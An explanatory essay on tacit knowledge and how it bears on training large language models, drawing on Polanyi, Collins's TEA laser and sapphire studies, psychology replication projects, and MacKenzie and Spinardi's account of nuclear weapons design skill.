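# Tacit Knowledge and the Training of Large AI Models

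## What tacit knowledge is and what training a large model involves

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and that perhaps nobody can. People learn it through practice or by working beside someone who has it. Its opposite, codified knowledge, is recorded in text, equations, diagrams or code, and a stranger can copy it without meeting its author. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy in the mid-twentieth century. Sociologists of science took it up in the 1970s, after finding that laboratories struggled to copy a new laser from published accounts, and later applied it to the design of nuclear weapons.

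Tacit knowledge now matters for artificial intelligence too. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes a lot of money, many chips, and people who know how to do it. Who can build a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world at a given date, depends partly on how many such people there are and how quickly others could learn. Some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on the number of people who already know how.

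### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that cyclists can stay upright with no idea, or quite the wrong idea, of how they do it. His explanation was that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. Attending to the parts spoils the skill. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Recognition works the same way. People know a familiar face at a glance, but any description they could give of it would fit millions of others.

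Of Polanyi's examples, medical diagnosis is probably the closest to training a model. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he thought the list useless to a student who had not learnt to apply it at the bedside. He argued that instruction always leaves a gap, and that teachers can still pass on skills because pupils close the gap by intelligent effort, discovering what the teacher could not tell them. He allowed that the gap can shrink. Motion studies identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which may help in training, but a learner who has mastered these fragments must still find the knack of coordinating them.

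Harry Collins, the sociologist who did the laser study, thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needed to be. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds.

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone could write it down but has not. A cook hands over a recipe and forgets to mention that the oven runs hot.
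- Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by living there. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, mentions knowing how close one may walk to a stranger without seeming rude. No rulebook covers it, and the norm varies from place to place and drifts over time.

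Collins holds that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that no one can foresee a way to spell out the collective kind. Most real activities mix all three. He notes that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on collective knowledge.

Both ends of this scheme have drawn objections. Polanyi gave a formula for keeping a bicycle upright, in which a rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Nobody can ride by that formula, but a robot with fast reactions might, and Collins concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of the book, objects that a robot's success is a fact about the task and has no bearing on how a human rider knows it. That seems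 right, and it means an engineer's skill could stay tacit for the engineer even if a machine does the same job by other means.

Collective tacit knowledge is more contentious. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence concerns only what people learn through interaction and does not show that a group itself holds knowledge. Taber likewise points out that a society's only source of knowledge is its members' brains. The dispute changes little for a laboratory that wants the skill, since on either view a newcomer acquires it by joining people who have it.

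### Secret, unwritten and unwritable

Know-how can be missing from the published record because its owners keep it secret, because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because nobody can. Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge do not quite match these reasons (he counts secrets as relational), but an older list of his helps to separate the reasons. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists when they visit one another's laboratories.

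Concealed knowledge is knowledge that its owner keeps secret. Taber objects to calling it tacit, because the owner knows it explicitly and everyone else is ignorant of it. The objection matters in practice because a company's secret data recipe may be written down clearly in an internal document, and anyone who obtained the file would have the recipe.

Two of the other kinds could be written down but haven't been. In what Collins calls mismatched salience, an experimenter does not realise that a visitor needs to know some detail, and the visitor does not know to ask. With unrecognised knowledge, the experimenter does something important without noticing that it matters, and the visitor picks up the same habit. The remaining two are closer to knowledge that nobody can write down. Ostensive knowledge has to be taught by pointing, showing or feeling, because words and pictures cannot convey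 it. Uncognised knowledge is like a native speaker's ability to form acceptable sentences without knowing how they do it. Collins left open whether science will one day explain all such abilities.

These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. Collins remarks that relational knowledge looks and feels just like the other kinds until somebody spells it out, because people can get it only through contact with someone who has it. So when a team fails to reproduce a published result, the failure suggests that something was missing but is very weak evidence of what it was. The remedies are quite different, since a leak can reveal a secret and a good question or a longer appendix can fill an omission, but only practice or an experienced colleague can supply what nobody can write down.

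Knowledge can also move from one category to another. Collins describes four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine: contact between people reveals the hidden details, science advances until people can explain what they were doing, the skill spreads through the community while still tacit, or someone builds a "turnkey" device that makes the skill unnecessary. All four could happen in the training of AI models, where the turnkey device would be software.

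### Making a large language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, the usual loss is

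L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.88 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 percent. At each training step the software runs a batch of text through the model, works out how the loss would change with each parameter, and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. A training run is one continuous process of this sort on a cluster of chips, and the cost is mostly compute: the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the chips that supply it.

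The companies with the strongest models publish only part of how they make them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a good public account of the whole process. It covers six fully open models, for which the team released the data, code and training records along with the weights. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It is competitive with strong open models of its size but a little behind the frontier. The report also lists contributors by area of work and marks the leads for several areas. The list doesn't show who made the final decisions, but it gives a fair idea of where decisions are made.

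**Data.** The work begins with collecting text and discarding much of it. The K2 team scored 7.75 billion web documents, about 6.75 trillion tokens, with three automatic quality classifiers and graded each document by the highest of its three scores. It also added about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it generated by other language models. The team chose not to check most of the synthetic solutions for correctness, reasoning that a worked problem with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. A data group of eleven core contributors made decisions like these, and its lead also led the data work for the later stages. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) illustrates the range of choices with 23 data recipes that differ in, for example, the source corpus, the strictness of the filters, the handling of duplicates and the mixing proportions.

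The K2 team also reports that reading documents directly was "one of the most valuable practices" in preparing the data, and it built a small tool that pulls up random samples. A newcomer can download the tool and follow the advice the same day, but still has to learn to recognize a faulty document on sight, and is in much the same position as Polanyi's medical student.

**Architecture and settings.** The architecture is the form of the function: how many layers, how wide, how they connect. Much of this is codified, and teams borrow it freely. For three of its models the K2 team took the depth, width and related dimensions from Qwen3, a published Chinese family, and for the two largest it followed a layer design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A team that wants to compare designs for itself can train each at several small sizes and fit a curve. The researchers behind *Olmo Hybrid* (2026)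 did so for three architectures with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain however large both became. The fitted curves came within about one percent of the measured losses. Engineers and researchers on the pretraining side make these choices, and in K2's case that group had thirteen core contributors and two leads.

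A full-size run is too expensive to repeat, so teams settle its main settings beforehand on small models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same practice, with a set of tests built for the purpose. An example from K2 shows how much judgement is still needed. The team first planned to train its largest model with a batch size close to the one DeepSeek had published for a similar amount of data. It then tried a scaled-down version of that batch, and one half as large, on small models of three widths, with nine learning rates for each combination. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On held-out text the gain was about one percent or less, and at one width the result was slightly worse. The team chose the halved batch, though another team might reasonably have wanted more evidence first.

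**The main pretraining run.** Pretraining is the first and largest stage, when the model learns to predict a broad range of data. Frontier models use thousands of chips or more for it. K2's largest model trained for 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, for a total of 15.1 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, this took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Infrastructure engineers decide how to divide the work among the chips. For this model, they spread each layer over the eight chips inside one server, where connections are fastest, and gave different servers different text.

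Most of the big decisions have been made by this point, but the team still changed the data mix nearly halfway through. Runs also go wrong, so a monitoring program watched the loss and, after a bad jump, restarted training from a saved copy, or checkpoint. The team deliberately left the program unable to resolve a failure that kept recurring at the same step. Its repeated restarts were the signal for an engineer to step in and decide how far back to go.

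**Post-training.** The later stages shape the model's behaviour and skills. Many teams now add a stage before them called mid-training. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes it as a shift towards the kinds of data that post-training will use, in longer stretches, and the K2 team trained its largest model on about 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage. Post-training itself usually combines fine-tuning on worked demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The K2 team trained five specialist versions of its largest model (for search and tool use, among others), merged their weights into one model in a few minutes, identified what the merged model still did badly, and targeted those weaknesses with a last round of demonstrations. The post-training group decides which skills to train and what counts as success. Recipes differ most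 between models in post-training. When the K2 team applied its mathematics recipe to its smallest model, the outputs lost their variety, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding instead.

**Evaluation.** Teams test the model throughout training and use the results to guide the choice of data and the later stages. The evaluation group picks the tests and decides exactly how to run them, which can affect the scores. Someone then has to decide what a bad score means. During mid-training of K2's 3.7-billion-parameter model, one general-knowledge score fell by about 28 points with no sign of trouble in the loss, then recovered by the next checkpoint tested. An engineer who had seen only the first result would have had to decide whether to stop training.

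The stages depend on one another, so someone also has to understand how they fit together. Several K2 contributors are each listed under data, training and evaluation. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists five people under technical leadership and work across areas, separately from those who advised or managed the programme.

### What would a well-supplied team still lack?

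What would a team of able software engineers and machine-learning graduates still lack if they had the money, the chips and every published document, but none of them had worked on a large training run? Those documents would include the whole K2 release, with its 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, records of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

By definition, the team would lack other companies' secrets. It would also lack details that no report mentions and judgement that no report could convey, and these are the harder part of the question. The team could recover some of this by trial and error, but doing so would take months and waste compute. So the answer has to list what the team would lack and also estimate how much later it would succeed than a team with experienced members, how many failed runs it would need first, and how far hiring one or two people who had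 done it before would close the gap.

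## How laboratories learned to build a laser and to measure sapphire

Sociologists have watched real laboratories in much the same position as that team. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed physicists in Britain as they tried to build a new kind of gas laser. About 25 years later, he studied a measurement on sapphire crystals that only a group in Moscow had been able to make for two decades. In both cases, contact with people who had already succeeded helped a great deal, but it is harder to say whether it was necessary.

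### The laser and the laboratories

In the late 1960s physicists tried to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. The laser needs an even discharge, but at high pressure the current tends to jump through the gas in an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser used pulses too short for an arc to form. It also sent the current across the laser's axis instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one running early in 1968, but the work stayed secret until 1970.

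The project was small by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A later design, the double discharge laser, might take several weeks because some parts could need complex machining.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. One was a defence laboratory, which he calls Grimbledon, one belonged to a different branch of government, and five were university departments. He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. To look for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles. He found three of the seven through the questionnaire, four through the grant applications and one through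 the citations, but no new ones. He interviewed members of each laboratory in depth, usually with a tour of the apparatus, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the know-how had reached Britain.

The laser was a good choice because success was obvious. In a Physics Today interview, *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the beam of a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. He had also tried to study gravitational-wave detectors in the 1970s, but could not tell which of them worked because physicists were still arguing about whether a good detector should detect anything. Scientists whose laser did not work knew that they had failed and that others had succeeded.

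### What the articles left out

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and moves of staff. Collins mapped the main transfers as twelve links between laboratories, four of which involved someone moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. One visit was often not enough, and builders who went home and failed would visit or telephone again.

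Every laboratory that taught another had a working laser of its own, possibly because a well-informed go-between is a poor substitute for someone who has built one. The evidence for this explanation is thin, consisting of two physicists' accounts of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

Part of the trouble was that the early articles weren't meant to teach anyone. Collins had no doubt that researchers wrote them almost entirely to claim priority, and some of his respondents thought the articles would have misled anyone trying to build a laser. A member of Origin told him that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In the 2021 interview, however, Collins remembered the journals as having very good information. The 1974 account is probably more reliable, at least on the early articles, because it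 is much closer to the events. If so, we can't infer much from their failure about how well a full and candid article would have worked.

The people who had built the laser did not fully understand it either. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the double discharge version worked. A British group outside the sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. The copy did not work, they could not explain why, and they gave up.

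One example of what was missing concerns inductance, the tendency of a circuit to resist a change in current, which matters in a device that depends on very fast pulses. A spokesman at Origin told Collins about another laboratory's laser that worked only because of the inductance of its transformer. At the time people thought this part insignificant, and the spokesman said only his previous experience had let him see its importance. Collins tells a slightly different story in the Physics Today interview. A builder who had visited a working laboratory would make a complicated metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. A builder with only a circuit diagram, which doesn't show the length of the wires, would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The lead to the electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. The transformer and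 the lead may have been separate incidents, or the story may have changed with retelling.

The other detail concerns the electrodes of one double discharge laser, for which the source laboratory supplied equations describing their curved shape. It gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one laboratory found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as the equipment for a laser might cost.

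With hindsight, it is easy to write down that the inductance must be kept low and that the exact shape of the electrodes isn't critical. In Collins's later terms, these facts were relational tacit knowledge, but somebody had to notice that they mattered before anyone could write them down. In the transformer's case, this took a person who had built such lasers before, and the ability to spot a fault is much harder to describe in an article than the fault itself.

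Gourlay argues in *'Tacit knowledge'* that this should not be called knowledge at all, because builders who used short leads without realising that the length mattered were ignorant of it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* contains a similar objection, that the short leads came from copying a design and nobody seems to have known anything about them. Both are probably right about the word. A newcomer could not have learned that the length mattered by asking the builders, but could have got the length right by copying the apparatus down to the position of the capacitor. Software is much easier to copy in this way. A copied training program includes every setting, even those whose importance nobody has noticed, though it does not include the cluster it ran on.

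### Competition between laboratories

The British universities hardly helped one another. The six laboratories other than Grimbledon formed fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of these neither laboratory had heard of the other's TEA laser work. But ignorance explains little of this, because nobody arranged a new contact after Collins told them the names. He later told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and that had no effect either.

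He attributed this mainly to competition. Small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright, but hosts could withhold information by showing only part of the apparatus or by answering questions without volunteering anything. One scientist told him, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Grimbledon was more generous, apparently because it was too far ahead to feel threatened.

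This complicates the main finding, because Collins's data cannot show how much of a visit's benefit came from information that laboratories had withheld and how much came from unwritten skill. If secrecy was most of the problem, laboratories with nothing to hide could have passed on far more in writing.

Teaching also took up much of the teachers' time. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that demands for lectures and conference appearances had halted the development programme for a year, and Grimbledon became less accessible as enquiries piled up. When people pass on know-how through personal contact, its spread depends on how much time a few experienced people can spare.

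### Measuring the ring of a sapphire

The sapphire case involved less rivalry and much more contact. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how long it goes on ringing after something sets it vibrating. For a crystal that vibrates f times a second,

Q = πfτ,

where τ is the time the vibration takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting size. The crystals in question vibrated about 40,000 times a second. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs as high as 4 × 10⁸, which at that frequency makes τ about 53 minutes. Before the summer of 1999 no other group had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, or a τ of less than seven minutes. The difference mattered to physicists who were planning new gravitational-wave detectors, because mirrors with a high Q would make the detectors more sensitive.

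A high Q reading was fairly good evidence of success, much as a working laser was. Energy can leak out of a crystal in many ways, making its Q look too low, but it is hard to add energy by accident. Still, some in the West doubted the Russian figures. Others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, perhaps grown for military use, and Collins found that the Moscow group had done nothing to clear this up.

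In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists might have given up then, but they had watched him work and trusted him. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after another week, including about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, so the high Q did not depend on using Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow team later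 repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The crystal hung in a loop of thread, clamped at its ends, inside a vacuum chamber, and a laser tracked the crystal's vibration as it died away. The apparatus was simple to describe, but stopping energy from escaping was difficult. The table lists what the Glasgow group learned and which of the five kinds of knowledge introduced earlier Collins assigned to each item.

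| Part of the experiment | Before the visits | What Checkhov did | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Glasgow pumped for about two and a half hours before each run | Halved the time and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Length of thread | About as long as in a full-size detector | As short as possible, so that the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal | Concealed or mismatched salience |
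| Clamp | Published accounts explained that it mattered | Adjusted it again and again by tiny amounts | Mainly ostensive |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | A trace of lard, or grease from his own skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |

Some of this was already in print. A 1985 book by Braginsky and two colleagues mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. It also has a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic because nothing on the page shows that the short thread was meant literally.

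The amount of grease was harder to convey. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by the greasy band the thread left on the crystal, and said there was "a feel for what's enough and what's too much". Checkhov would grease the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method, found that only some people had suitable skin, and began to record in the notebook whose grease they had used.

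Collins put nothing in the uncognised category, because both groups shared a scientific language. Someone could probably have written out most of the table in a page or two once both groups knew what belonged in it. The grease would have been the hardest entry to describe, although photographs of good and bad bands might have helped.

Western groups were trying to replicate the result for only some of the 20-year lag. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for "at least some" of the delay, but distrust and weak ties between Russian and Western scientists also contributed. The Glasgow group got its first high reading after about a year of close collaboration, which began with its visit to Moscow.

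### Reporting how hard it was

The Glasgow physicists thought patience was the main thing they had learned. They used to accept a value of Q after a morning of runs that gave the same result. Checkhov would go on for days, changing one thing slightly at a time, before he believed such a result. He knew how hard the measurement was, even for someone who had done it before.

Collins therefore proposed that experimenters report the difficulty of their work along with its result, which he called a "second order measure of skill". In his illustration, a team writes that its first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, but that a new sample now takes around seven two-hour runs, with a range of one to 13. A newcomer who had failed 30 times could see from this that it was too early to give up. Collins compared this to learning to ride a bicycle, where anyone who thought it took one minute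 would fall off for a few minutes and conclude that nobody could ride.

The proposal would add a few lines to each paper, and Collins conceded that under current conventions such an admission would look like weakness. Newcomers would still not learn from it what they were doing wrong, but it would help them decide how long to keep trying, which the published literature leaves almost entirely to guesswork.

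### Was contact necessary?

Collins has strong evidence that contact helped the builders, but much weaker evidence that they needed it. He accepted in 1974 that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without even reading the literature. He also noted that Grimbledon and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser. The sapphire study has a similar case. In July 1999, within weeks of the Glasgow result, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian measurement, using tungsten wire instead of silk. An American group had also measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method.

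The laser sample was also small, and Collins does not say how many laboratories seriously tried to work from written sources alone. If "several" unsuccessful attempts means four, a method that worked a third of the time would fail all four times about one time in five. No one assigned laboratories at random to read or to visit, and a laboratory that could arrange a visit had little reason to keep trying without one. Collins also called the case atypical, and probably unusually suitable for illustrating his argument, because the field was new and the physicists had learned little of the relevant skill during their training.

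Later articles were far more detailed. One in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* had scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special machining tool and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote in 1974, an American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from this article, and he did not yet know the result. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, it switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite and contracted out the machining. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* quotes a passage from Collins's 2010 book in which he wrote that scientists who used only published papers failed, even when the papers had this much detail. He may have based this on later interviews, but the attempt he described in 1974 could not have tested the article alone, because the laboratory telephoned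 the authors first.

That call shows that very little contact may sometimes be enough. It was about tolerances, and another laboratory had lost months of work because of a mistaken belief about them. A laboratory could also avoid learning the skill by buying the laser from one of two Canadian manufacturers, as one British laboratory did after failing to build its own.

Together, the two studies suggest that contact usually saves time and sometimes keeps a project from failing, and that a capable group can succeed without it if it is willing to spend longer. They do not show how much longer this generally takes.

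### Replication in psychology

Collins studied physicists who published little about their methods, at a time when sharing a full record was difficult. Today's psychologists are a useful comparison because many try to write everything down. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, followed 16 Dutch-funded projects that tried to repeat earlier studies in psychology and neighbouring fields. They interviewed the leaders of all 16 and about 20 other researchers, and observed the work in six of the projects.

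Many of the researchers at first assumed that they only had to follow the original instructions. They soon found gaps, and many had to consult the original authors. One said her team could not have reproduced the analysis without talking to the people who wrote the paper, even though she thought it was very good. Protocols written for others to copy had the same problem. A manager on several multi-laboratory projects regularly asked the protocol writers for clarification, and his team once went through the document with them in a video meeting.

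Some of the work also had to be learned through practice and example. One research assistant had to learn to be cold and strict enough to put participants under stress, so she copied her supervisor and rehearsed. The supervisor also liked her trainees to go through the procedure as participants, so that they would know how it felt. A researcher teaching an assistant to use an eye tracker could offer little more than advice to practise on a roommate, stay calm and get a feeling for it.

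The psychologists' experience supports Collins on the limits of written instructions, even when they are meant to be complete. It also suggests that remote contact can fill many of the gaps. A message to the original author or a video call often settled what an instruction meant, but the training in manner and handling happened face to face.

Psychologists, however, usually have no sign as clear as a smoking wall that they have repeated an experiment correctly. The editorial *Replication studies hold the key to generalization* (2022) describes a project that Brian Nosek led in 2015 to repeat 100 psychology studies. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 35 of the repeats found one in the same direction. Some of the teams repeating the studies may have lacked a skill, but some of the original effects may never have been real. A team that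 copies a fully open language model can check its work more easily, because it can compare its loss with the original's throughout the training run.

To avoid arguments later, the Dutch-funded researchers tried to agree in advance on what would count as success, and recorded the criteria in a public plan. One team repeated a study in which 98 percent of participants had behaved as predicted. Some members thought 50 percent would be enough, but the team settled on 75, partly because reviewers might find the lower figure too lenient. Agreeing in advance did not always prevent arguments. In one project across many laboratories, the result met the criteria in most laboratories but not all. Some members thought in hindsight that the criteria were too strict and that every laboratory had succeeded. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues report that the team agreed on the data but still argued at length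 over how to word the paper.

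## Nuclear weapons design and whether unused skill is lost

In the laser and sapphire studies, somebody always had the skill, and the difficulty was passing it on. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether a skill could also disappear if nobody used it. They studied nuclear weapons, a technology that most people thought impossible to lose. One group of prominent American scholars had compared their discovery to that of fire. MacKenzie reprinted the paper almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

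They called the possible loss "uninvention", and their argument for it has four steps.

1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes judgement as well as physics, and no document contains all of that judgement.
2. Designers acquire it over years, by comparing their predictions with test results and by working beside older designers.
3. Skills that nobody practises decay, and the people who have them retire and die. If design and production stopped for long enough (the paper suggests two generations) and nobody trained successors, the judgement might vanish.
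4. Documents and perhaps some old weapons would survive, but they would not be enough to copy from. Anyone who wanted new weapons would have to rediscover the rest, and this need not be any easier than discovering it the first time.

This can happen without anyone forgetting any physics. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that widely published knowledge is permanent, barring a catastrophe, but they claim that rebuilding from it would be more like reinvention than copying. They support the first two steps of their argument with the history of Los Alamos, interviews with designers, and the record of later national programmes.

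### Los Alamos needed far more people than planned

When the American bomb project opened its Los Alamos laboratory in 1943, physicists already understood most of the nuclear physics they needed. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, reasoning that the bomb itself would be easy once the factories had produced the nuclear material. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

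Some of the growth came from a decision to do more of the chemical work on site, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of it to practical jobs that had looked simple. The physicists had expected to get some hardware from the armed forces, for example, but nobody made anything suitable, so they had to design it themselves. The laboratory also hired an entomologist because it needed people who could handle tiny samples.

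So published physics was clearly not enough, but the missing knowledge wasn't necessarily tacit. It could have been written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering that the physicists had not expected to need. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the histories suggest it was tacit, though they admit that historians were not trying to answer this question. The staff's growth to nearly 80 times the planned size may also reflect the amount of work more than the kind of knowledge it took.

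### What designers said about judgement

The interviews are more direct evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists, about unclassified matters. By the late 1980s the designers had simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they said even the best only approximated reality. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive power came within 25 percent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and no one knew why. Designers therefore relied on a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter.

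One designer had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and given up because the subject was "too dynamic", though someone else might have got further. Interviewees agreed that the skill took a long time to learn. A new designer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One interviewee thought the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about 70.

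Younger designers learned by taking their simulations and their readings of test results to senior colleagues, who checked them. Every design went through a long review by others before production, so the judgement belonged partly to the group. Designers also had to use this judgement after production began. When a part was nicked or scratched, the factory asked the laboratory whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system.

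The designers had a motive to overstate the importance of their judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that only testing would maintain their skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A bigger limitation is that most interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, designed close to the point where a small error causes failure. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that simpler weapons tolerate more error and may need less judgement.

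### How long later programmes took

If documents were enough, a country with a good description of a working weapon should have been able to build one fairly easily. The table gives the chronology for the five countries with the best-documented programmes.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
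| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | No | Apparently not |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | No | Apparently not |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow while working at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said his scientists and engineers still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". When he asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

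More than 20 members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory so that the British could avoid repeating the work. The first plans, in 1944, were for an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself. By then the team had also changed the design it had set out to copy.

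All the later programmes took longer than the American one, but it isn't clear how much of that time was spent acquiring skill. Each country also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which usually cost far more than the design work. The British, who had people with experience, took a year longer than the Soviets, who had only documents. But Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while the British one had fewer resources and struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. Such differences could easily hide the benefit of contact with experienced people.

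Livermore comes closer to a fair test because it did not have to produce its own material. It opened in 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory. Its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but only a few had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, one of them leaving the tower that held the device standing, and it had no success until March 1955. The failures were partly due to Livermore's choice to try something different from the Los Alamos designs. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against any strong claim that newcomers cannot succeed without contact with experienced designers.

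Pakistan's experience suggests that building a nuclear weapon takes a lot of work even with a proven design. American officials said that China had given Pakistan such a design, and that Pakistani engineers still took several years to master part of it. One official, whom MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, compared the design to a cake recipe, which does not guarantee that a cook's first cake will succeed.

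### Why knowing it can be done helps

MacKenzie and Spinardi's most important qualification is that later programmes knew the task was possible. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research project into an all-out effort. The British test of 1952 weakened a belief in France that only a superpower could build such a weapon, and the French government committed itself two years later. Newcomers also learned from earlier successes which approaches worked, and saved a great deal of money by dropping the others. This information would survive any pause in weapons design, so reinvention would always be easier than the original invention in at least this respect.

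Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less at this stage. But the Americans had also lost time to serious doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb could work at all. Later countries didn't have to share those doubts, which may explain part of their speed. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from the dates alone.

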